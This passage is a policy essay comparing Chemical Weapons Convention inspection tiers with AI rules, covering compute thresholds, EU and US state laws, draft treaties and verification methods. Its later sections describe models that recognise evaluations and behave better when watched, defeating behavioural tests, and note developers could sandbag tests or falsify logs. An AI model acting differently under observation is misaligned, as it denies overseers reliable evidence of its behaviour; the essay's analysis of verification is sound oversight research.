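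Governments disagree about how to allocate inspections among "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), since some of these plants could switch to making a weapons ingredient much faster than others. Broadly, Western governments have wanted more OCPF inspections, aimed at plants with flexible equipment. Many developing countries have argued that the schedules already rank the risks, so inspectors should concentrate on scheduled chemicals. The performance of the method for selecting OCPFs for inspection was on the agenda again in 2024.

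Inspectors could visit plants with flexible equipment much more often if they targeted them. Suppose 10 percent of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), or 444 sites, have such equipment. If every site had equal odds of inspection, inspectors would visit about 14 of these plants a year and reach each one about every 32 years. If they reserved half of their 137 annual visits for these plants, they would reach each one about every six and a half years, and its chance of a visit in ten years would rise from 27 percent to 81 percent. The other 3,997 sites would then wait an average of 58 years between visits.

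Declarations for "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs) are too vague to show the OPCW which plants are flexible. A better method of selecting plants for inspection therefore needs fuller declarations, which would create more work for thousands of companies and give other governments more sensitive information.

The selection of sites also gives weight to a fair geographical spread, which conflicts with choosing sites by risk if the flexible plants are concentrated in a few countries. The limit on inspections in each country makes this conflict worse. If a country had 1,000 sites and 100 of them were flexible, inspectors could visit each flexible plant at most once every five years, and only if they ignored the other 900 sites and all of the country's Schedule 3 sites.

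The treaty also lets proposals from States Parties influence which plants are drawn for inspection. The Conference was due to decide in the treaty's third year how governments should make these proposals. A government might have useful intelligence about a suspicious plant, but it might also propose a rival's factories to cause trouble.

There is also a good argument for choosing some plants at random. If inspectors were known to visit only flexible plants, a cheat would do better to hide a small production line at a factory that makes one product. Random visits to such factories keep that option risky, even though inspectors will find nothing at nearly all of them. The best balance between random and targeted visits depends on how reliably the OPCW can identify a risky plant before inspectors arrive, and with the present declarations it would be unwise to abandon random selection.

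## What could take the place of a scheduled chemical in AI rules

Inspectors at a chemical plant know what to look for because the treaty gives them lists of chemicals. AI inspectors would need a substitute, and a good one would do three jobs that a scheduled chemical does:

- **Identity.** A laboratory can confirm that a sample is thiodiglycol, and a laboratory in a rival country should get the same answer.
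- **Quantity.** A company can weigh its stock, so everyone can tell whether a factory has passed 10 tonnes.
- **A known link to harm.** Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of mustard gas, which is why governments agreed to monitor it.

Lawmakers and researchers have suggested five main substitutes, and none of them does all three jobs.

| Measure | Can outsiders confirm it? | Does it have a unit? | How close is it to harm? |
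|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Only with the developer's records or monitoring of the chips | Yes, though laws count it differently | Loosely connected |
| Hardware in one place | Yes, for large sites | Yes, chips or FLOPS | Very loosely connected |
| Measured capability | Yes, with access to the model, but results vary with the method | Only scores on particular tests | Closely connected |
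| The developer's size or spending | Yes, from its accounts | Yes, money | Hardly connected |
| Use | Often, once a product is on sale | No | Directly connected, but sometimes visible only afterwards |

### The lines now in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a model that only forecasts the weather or transcribes speech does not count, even if its training exceeded the lower threshold.

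The Commission raised the lower line while drafting the guidelines. A working paper had suggested 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. The final guidelines list eight small models as examples, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that training them took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. All eight are above the draft line, but at least one is below the final one.

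Three American states use a higher compute threshold and add a revenue threshold. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a broad, general model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds.

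| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, usually above 10²³ FLOP | Keep technical documents, summarise the training data, have a copyright policy | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, keep the model secure, report serious incidents | August 2025 |
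| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report on risks from internal use | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | January 2027 |
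| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | As in New York | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | As in New York, but with a yearly statement, plus a yearly independent audit | Statement in January 2027, framework and audit in January 2028 |

The Illinois details come from the bill as the legislature printed it before final passage. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the 2028 date for audits.

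The European duties applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent companies the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

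None of these laws copies the Convention's two thresholds, a lower quantity for declaration and a higher one for inspection. The European threshold of 10²⁵ works like the one for declaration, since a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. But no higher threshold triggers routine evaluations. The Commission may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when documents don't establish whether the company is complying.

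Illinois's law comes closest to the Convention's graded inspections. Every frontier developer there will have to publish and report, but only the large ones will have to let outsiders check. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this "independent verification" the law's significant new requirement. However, a company reaches the audit tier by earning more money, regardless of how large its models become. Under the Convention, a chemical company that makes 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor is open to inspection even if it never sells any.

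Bargaining shaped California's tiers much as it shaped the chemical schedules. An earlier version of SB 53 required audits too, starting in 2030, and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the bill's supporters dropped the audits and raised the threshold to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns.

### The case for compute

Training compute is a real quantity, and a developer can estimate it in two independent ways. One starts from the model's design. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers in the model's weights) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

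6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the time they run. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip achieves 40 percent of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who obtained both estimates for one model could compare them, much as chemical inspectors compare a plant's stock with its purchases and sales.

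A developer also knows the approximate figure in advance, because it has to plan the model and reserve the chips, so the European Union can demand notice before a model reaches the threshold. California's law directs state officials, when they review its definitions each year, to prefer ones that developers can apply before training starts.

A rule that covered only the largest training runs would affect few developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out such runs, and that they do so only once or twice a year. If that is still roughly true, an inspectorate could examine every one, whereas the OPCW visits about 3 percent of the plants that make unscheduled chemicals in a year.

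Compute is harder for an outsider to verify. Anyone with a copy of Llama's weights can count its 405 billion parameters, but they have to rely on Meta for the number of training tokens, which is also needed to estimate compute. Ansari's hardware survey found in April 2026 that the European, American and British regimes all relied on compute figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to check them. In November, several campaign groups wrote to European leaders about the same weakness. They want the European Union to be able to verify companies' claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

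This is a serious gap, though chemical inspectors also rely mostly on records. An inspector who distrusts the records can ask for a sample, but nothing in a model's weights would settle a dispute about compute as clearly.

Training compute is also measured less exactly than tonnes of a chemical. The European guidelines accept estimates within 30 percent of the true figure, so a company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. They count the compute used to generate artificial training data, including discarded data, but not failed experiments. California's law counts the original training run and any later training but has no rule for artificial data, so the same model could have different totals under the two sets of rules.

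### The case against compute

The main objection to using compute is that it is too weak an indicator of danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors could prove a developer stayed below a limit without showing that the limit addresses the risk. Nobody can explain why the 10²⁵th operation matters the way chemists can explain why the ingredients of mustard gas do.

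There are four ways for a model to become more capable than its training compute suggests.

**Later training.** After the long first stage of training, developers train models to reason through problems by rewarding correct answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this can greatly improve performance with very little extra compute. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that many proposed thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly among the most advanced. The American laws do count the compute used in later training, but this doesn't help much if a small amount greatly improves the model.

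Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and get much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's legislators tried to address this in an earlier text of the RAISE Act. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that text also covered smaller models with similar abilities if the computing had cost more than $5 million, but the final text leaves them out.

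**Computing at the time of use.** A model often does better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the user uses more computing on each answer. None of the compute thresholds in that survey includes computing during use.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further. Under the European guidelines, a company that does so normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore add 10²⁵ FLOP of training, which equals the Act's systemic-risk threshold, and probably still not count as the new model's provider. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead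 of 2 August deadline* calls the one-third rule "indicative", so the Commission could decide otherwise in an extreme case.

Defenders of compute lines mostly accept these points. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, find that researchers see compute as an "initial filter", which picks out models for a closer look. This is a good answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, since the closer look can clear them. It is a weaker answer on distillation and open weights, because the filter would miss a small but dangerous model.

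Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models. In early 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* called 10²⁴ the most cautious choice but warned that it might burden developers unnecessarily. The three American states chose 10²⁶, which the paper said would cover only models beyond the frontier at the time, with new abilities that would be hard to predict.

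### Measured capability

Tests of what a model can do measure its potential for harm more directly than a compute threshold does. They can identify a small but dangerous model that the threshold would miss, and clear a huge model that only predicts the weather. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already sort their own models this way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes their frameworks, in which reaching a defined level of ability triggers stronger security and tighter controls on a model's release. OpenAI's April 2025 version, for example, has a "High" level for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and a "Critical" level for models that could open up new ones.

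Two testers may get different scores for the same model. Scholefield and colleagues note that scores can change a lot with the wording of the questions. Scores also depend on the tools and time the tester gives the model. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could test its model badly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has said that evaluations cannot yet work as a "certification" that a system is safe.

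Test scores don't have a proper unit either. A factory with 20 tonnes of a chemical has twice as much as one with 10, but a model that answers 60 percent of biology questions correctly is not twice as dangerous as one that answers 30 percent.

A high score can also be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may know a lot of biology and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti recommends tests whose results would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of what non-experts can do with a model's help. Such trials are slow, however, and a regulator might need one for each new model.

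Righetti's point is less of a problem for regulators who only want to decide where to look. They can use an easy test to clear the models that fail it, which will be most of them, and save the expensive tests for those that pass. A developer would have to spend some time and effort on a false alarm, as a chemical company does on a routine inspection.

Another problem is who sets the levels. Chemical companies don't write the convention's schedules, but California's law makes each large AI developer define the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature defined that risk as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. But it left each company to decide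 which test results would indicate such a risk.

Companies can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York and Illinois. The fines give the frameworks some force, but they also give companies a reason to write vague ones. This will also be a problem for Illinois's auditors, who will check whether companies have followed rules that they largely wrote themselves.

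A shared set of government tests would solve part of this problem. If two institutes ran the same questions on the same model weights, with the same tools and time limits, their results should be close. That would be a reasonable equivalent of testing a chemical in a laboratory, although it would measure only how the model did on that test.

The European Union partly combines the two measures, compute and ability. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can submit test results to argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the stricter class, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientists. This seems better than using compute alone, because the threshold determines who has to make the case, and evidence about ability can still change a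 model's class in either direction.

### Hardware, money and use

A rule could instead apply to any site with more than a certain number of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists draft treaties that would license or monitor sites above thresholds ranging from 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, to about 1,000. Inspectors can visit a large site, and a chip threshold covers running models as well as training them, which matters more as use grows. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that the industry uses about four times as much computing to run models as to train them. But the number of chips shows only what a site could do, not whether it hosts a weapons project or a shopping website.

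The developer's size is the easiest measure to check, because companies already report their revenue to tax authorities and investors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* gives another reason to use it. Companies may come to update their models constantly, and regulators could then no longer point to a single model with a single compute total, but they could still identify the company.

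But a developer's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors and had no product to sell could train one of the world's most capable models and stay out of the tier for large developers. A threshold based on compute spending would include it. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a cost of more than $100 million, according to another California Assembly analysis. New York's earlier text also had a spending threshold, but both states now use revenue.

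A more serious flaw of using revenue in an arms-control treaty is that it could leave out government laboratories. The New York and Illinois laws define a developer as a person, company or other nongovernmental organisation, so neither covers military laboratories. The Convention's strictest rules do apply to such laboratories, because governments are the main holders of Schedule 1 chemicals.

Sorting by use is the closest of the five to the general-purpose criterion. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows the Act's separate tiers for AI products as a pyramid, with prohibited practices at the top, followed by high-risk uses, uses that only require openness with the public, and everything else. The rules for high-risk uses will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. These tiers suit software with a fixed purpose but are much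 less useful for a general model, which may help one customer with homework and another with fraud.

### Three models under each measure

The measures can give very different results for the same models. This example includes two real models, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-5. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from Meta's own report, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

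The third model is hypothetical but realistic. A small security firm downloads DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with open weights that took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and trains it further on hacking tasks with another 10²³ FLOP. 64 H100-class chips running at 40 percent of top speed could do the extra training in about 45 days. Suppose the result is better at breaking into computers than either of the first two models, though worse at most other things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data can be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores.

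| | Llama 3.1-405B | GPT-5 | Hacking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| European line, 10²⁵ | Above | Above | Below |
| American states' line, 10²⁶ | Below | Below | Below |
| Hardware for the latest training | Thousands of chips | Probably thousands of chips | 64 chips |
| Developer's revenue over $500 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hacking ability (assumed) | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
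| Who can use it | Anyone with enough hardware | OpenAI's customers | The firm and its clients |

The hacking model ranks last by compute, hardware and revenue, but first on the one test that concerns hacking. The European rules would not treat the security firm as the model's provider, because its extra training used only 3 percent as much compute as DeepSeek's original training, far below the threshold of one third.

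The two compute thresholds can also classify the same model differently. Llama and GPT-5 are both in the European Union's strictest class, but GPT-5's compute would have to be about 50 percent higher than Epoch AI estimates for California's law to count it as a frontier model. If the estimate is right, OpenAI would not have to send California a report on GPT-5, though it may still be a frontier developer because of another model.

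Under the compute threshold, Llama falls in the same category as GPT-5, which is far more capable despite having used less than twice the compute. Llama came out in 2024, before reasoning models were common.

Tiers based on use would have to put identical copies of a model in different classes if their holders used them differently. A security firm may lawfully use its copy to attack a client's network with the client's permission, but a thief who copied the weights could use them to rob a bank.

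Phosgene was also hard to classify, because its danger justified a stricter schedule and its wide commercial use a looser one. But once the negotiators had put it on Schedule 3, the question was largely settled, because phosgene remains the same substance after a customer buys it. A customer can significantly change an open-weight AI model in a few weeks, so whoever classifies models would have to keep checking whether the classification still applied.

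A mixed rule would handle this example better than any single measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests setting several thresholds, some based on general ability and others on specific dangers, and covering any system that crosses at least one. Under such a rule, the hacking model would qualify by its test score and GPT-5 by its general ability. But someone would first have to test the hacking model, and a regulator could not find it by looking at models' size, cost or owner.

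### Sarin and the chip cluster

Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry that finding a cluster of chips, unlike finding sarin, would give inspectors no reason for suspicion, because chips have many civilian uses and sarin has none.

The objection's facts are right, but it compares a product with a factory. A chip cluster is general-purpose equipment, and its closest counterpart in the Convention is a multipurpose plant among the "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs).

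Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) made up about 88 percent of the industrial sites open to inspection at the end of 2024. The Convention is therefore a precedent for monitoring equipment with mostly innocent uses.

The 200-tonne threshold for "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs) picks out plants large enough to warrant oversight, although 200 tonnes of an unscheduled chemical isn't considered dangerous in itself. Training compute has a similar role in AI law, and it looks much more sensible as a counterpart to this tonnage than to a schedule.

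AI rules have also had a counterpart to the Convention's lower threshold of 30 tonnes for chemicals that contain elements common in chemical weapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A lower compute threshold for certain kinds of training data would follow the Convention closely. It might also cover the hacking model in the example, if the firm declared its data honestly.

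The lightest chemical tier works partly because inspectors at an OCPF can check for chemicals from the strictest tier, Schedule 1, which should not be there. AI rules do not yet have a strictest tier whose contents everyone would recognise, so AI inspectors have no such list to check against. They could test the models they found at a data centre for dangerous abilities, but a model with a high score would often be lawful, and people would disagree about what the score meant.

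Inspections of OCPFs are also rare and brief. A visit every 32 years would not reassure anyone who thinks a single training run could end in disaster. An AI inspectorate could make longer and more frequent visits if it covered only the largest clusters, since there are far fewer of them than chemical plants.

The biggest difference between a chemical plant and a computing cluster is probably how fast the equipment can switch tasks. A plant that changes products has to drain, clean and refit its equipment, and it may leave traces that a laboratory can find. A cluster can stop one program and start another within minutes. Inspectors who saw it training a medical model on Tuesday would know very little about what it ran on Monday, so an AI declaration would have to account for everything the chips had done since the last visit.

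## Grading declaration and inspection for data centres and models

Plans for checking AI tend to rely on constant monitoring or advance approval because a cluster can change tasks within minutes, whereas the OPCW uses yearly declarations and occasional visits. Four plans from 2025 and 2026 set out what developers and data centres would have to report and how closely inspectors would look at them.

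### Four plans for AI inspections

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty to ban superintelligence divides training runs into three bands and sets separate rules for older models and for hardware.

| What the rule covers | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | Nothing |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | A report beforehand, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and approved techniques only |
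| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of models older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | A declared site with continuous monitoring, and an updated register every 90 days |

An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their top speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster at the 16-chip limit could therefore train a model in the monitored band but would struggle to reach the banned one.

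The middle band is stricter than anything in the chemical treaty. The developer must hand over its training code and give officials supervised access to its data, and either country's inspectors can refuse the training run. OPCW inspectors have no such veto, even over Schedule 1 chemicals. Scher and colleagues want approval before training because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training.

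The draft treaty is more lenient towards sensitive sites. A data centre that matters to national security might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. That would make the treaty easier to sign, but a military data centre is one of the places a rival would most want to see.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a single compute threshold, which government AI safety institutes would set and revise. Public testers with deep access would examine any model above the threshold at intervals during development, while accredited private firms could audit the company's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the company pause.

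The earlier proposals they review start regulating anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, and some have several tiers. One, by Tolga Bilge, would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This resembles the Convention's rule that a country must make most of its Schedule 1 chemicals at one small approved facility, except that all countries would share the laboratory.

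Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a "pause button" for large training runs, propose the plan that copies the OPCW most directly. In place of chemical declarations, it would have a global register of chips, each given an identifier at the factory, and compulsory reports on data centres. For verification, they suggest signals from the chips, cloud companies' usage logs linked to named customers, audits of major data centres and challenge inspections. They mention the schedules as part of the OPCW's system but don't offer a graded equivalent. Their plan has a single power threshold for registering chips and a single ceiling for training runs.

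Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala University, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. Inspectors working for an international institution used remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of inspectors sent by one country to another. The Uppsala plan therefore begins with a monitoring network that collects power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and any data companies volunteer. Inspectors would then visit top-tier sites routinely, but other sites only after an anomaly or at a government's request. Without random visits, a lower-tier company whose remote data looked normal might never be inspected.

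### Whether stricter checks follow greater danger

The idea of grading assumes that governments will accept closer checks on more dangerous things. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tested this on 31 arms-control agreements from the same Uppsala database. They gave each agreement a score from 0 to 100 for the intensity of its verification, based on six features:

- the number of checking mechanisms
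- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or a country can delay or refuse them
- whether the agreement provides for countries' own surveillance, such as satellites
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than agreements on low-risk ones. But the individual scores vary a lot.

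| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | American and Soviet medium-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ weapons | 18.82 |
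| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Biological weapons are among the most dangerous on the list, yet their treaty scores about half as high as an agreement on observation flights. Wan and colleagues attribute such outliers to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks because each had to accept them in return. Agreements among many countries tend to have weaker checks, even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

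The method has several weaknesses. The team chose the weights, giving the most to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and other weights would change the ranking (their online tool lets users try this). Deciding which weapons counted as high-risk also required judgment. The scores measure what agreements provide for, so a treaty can earn points for a power nobody uses, such as the Convention's challenge inspections. An average gap across 31 agreements cannot show that danger caused the stricter checks. Wan and colleagues don't discuss a score for the Convention.

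Still, the pattern suggests that an agreement between the United States and China could have much stricter checks than a global one. This supports Scher and colleagues' proposal to give those two countries their own inspectors. Wan and colleagues expect AI checks to consist mostly of reports and agreed triggers, because deep access to systems and training data is harder to arrange and justify. However, a few months after their April 2026 workshop, two leading AI companies began giving outsiders access.

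### The chemical tools, one by one

Most of the OPCW's tools have a plausible AI version, though several depend on technology that engineers haven't finished.

| Chemical tool | For a data centre | For a model | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual declaration | Location, owner, chips, connections and work done | Planned compute, code, data and test results | Yes for basic facts, but outsiders cannot reliably confirm compute |
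| Facility agreement | Terms for meters, escorts and entry to halls | Terms for access to weights, logs and staff | Yes, as private contracts |
| Records | Job logs, power readings and chip purchases | Training logs and saved copies of the model | Partly, since a dishonest owner could falsify logs |
| Sampling | Rerunning a piece of declared work | Setting the model tasks and examining its internal workings | Partly |
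| Managed access | Covered equipment and sealed analysis | Tests on the company's premises, with only the results leaving | Partly |
| Random visits to a residual class | Counting chips at mid-sized sites | Spot tests of smaller models | Simple to do, but nobody has set up an international inspectorate |

A yearly declaration would come too late, because a developer could plan, train and release a model between one declaration and the next. Scher and colleagues ask for a report before each monitored run and 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder form of advance notice, requiring Schedule 2 sites to declare their plans for the coming year.

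Inspectors could use records to account for a data centre's computing time, much as chemical inspectors account for stocks of chemicals. In one of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, readings from power meters and other sensors provide an estimate of how much work the chips did, and inspectors check whether the declared jobs add up to that total.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and runs for 30 days, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours. The owner declares 4.5 million for training, 2.2 million for serving customers and 0.3 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves 0.2 million unexplained, or just under 3 percent. If each chip achieved 40 percent of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the missing time could hide:

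200,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP

This is nearly three times the extra training that the hypothetical security firm needed for its hacking model. An error that a chemical inspector might attribute to evaporation could therefore conceal a dangerous project, and a power meter would have to be very accurate to rule out such a project. Baker and colleagues aim only to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, but the missing time here equals fewer than 300 chips running for one month.

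**Interviews** need no new technology. OPCW inspectors may already question staff, and Baker and colleagues rank interviews and whistleblower programmes among the methods that need the least preparation. Engineers who worked on a secret training run would know about it even if it was missing from the logs. How well interviews work depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around monitoring devices in or beside the chips until substantial further research is done.

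Under managed access, AI inspectors could run only an agreed set of tests on the developer's own machines and take away only the scores. At a data centre, they could analyse logs on a small sealed cluster that both sides had checked, which would output only whether the logs matched the declared work. Nobody has yet built such a system and tested it thoroughly against attack.

Random visits to ordinary data centres would be the easiest tool to copy from the Convention. A small team could count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and ask to see the job logs. The team would learn whether the owner had declared the hardware honestly, but much less about how the chips had been used.

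### Sampling something that can react

A chemical sample cannot react to being tested. AI has two possible equivalents, and only one of them shares this advantage.

One way to check a declared training run is to repeat parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with the code and data it used. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the declared training from the saved copy at the start of each, and compare the result with the next copy. If the developer used different data or did extra work, the two should not match.

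The chance of catching a false record depends mainly on how many intervals inspectors repeat. If a developer falsified 5 percent of the intervals and inspectors repeated 50, the inspectors would have about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of repeating at least one false interval. If they repeated 20, the chance would be 64 percent.

The compute required could be a problem for large models. If Meta had saved 1,000 copies while training Llama 3.1-405B, repeating 50 intervals would take 5 percent of the original compute, or 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is almost half the compute used for all of DeepSeek-R1. Shorter intervals would reduce the compute needed for each repetition, but the company would have to store more copies of a very large file.

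Inspectors also have to decide how closely results must match, because chips can produce slightly different answers when they repeat the same work. A dishonest developer might write code or choose data that passes the check while doing something else. Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

The second equivalent is to sample the model's behaviour through evaluations, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often suspect they are being evaluated.

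More testing does not necessarily help. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks:

| How many tests the model recognises and behaves well in | Chance of seeing the danger in 3,000 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 95 percent |
| Nine in ten | 26 percent |
| All | Zero |

If a model recognises nine tests in ten, inspectors can compensate by running ten times as many, but no number of tests is enough if it recognises all of them. A chemist who distrusts a result can repeat the analysis, whereas a model may recognise the repeated test for the same reason it recognised the original.

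The problem is worse when inspectors are testing what a model would do unprompted than when they are testing what it can do. To find out whether a model can write a cyberattack, they need its best performance, and they can make a hidden ability more likely to appear by giving the model better tools or training it briefly on similar tasks. A staged test is a poor way to find out whether the model would launch an attack unprompted, because inspectors need to see how it behaves naturally.

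Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this awareness as one of three reasons why outsiders should not rely on testing a finished model just before its release. The other two are that a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and that safety depends partly on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as its employees, so that they can study a model throughout training and in real work.

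Chemical inspectors rarely depend on samples, and AI inspectors should probably treat behavioural tests as one piece of evidence alongside logs, interviews and the model's internal workings. A bad result is still informative, since a model that misbehaves even when it detects signs of a test is unlikely to be safer otherwise.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. This arrangement is the nearest equivalent to resident AI inspectors. Anthropic's reason for it resembles the case for confidential chemical inspections. The company cannot publish everything about its safety work, because some details would help criminals and others are commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

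Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

Two METR reviews of the same Anthropic risk report show how much the terms of a review matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was conducted under older terms. The reviewers saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing.

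METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, also drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. This is a little like the "uncertainty" that OPCW inspectors can report when a host withholds something, since the information stays secret but others learn that it is missing and how much it matters.

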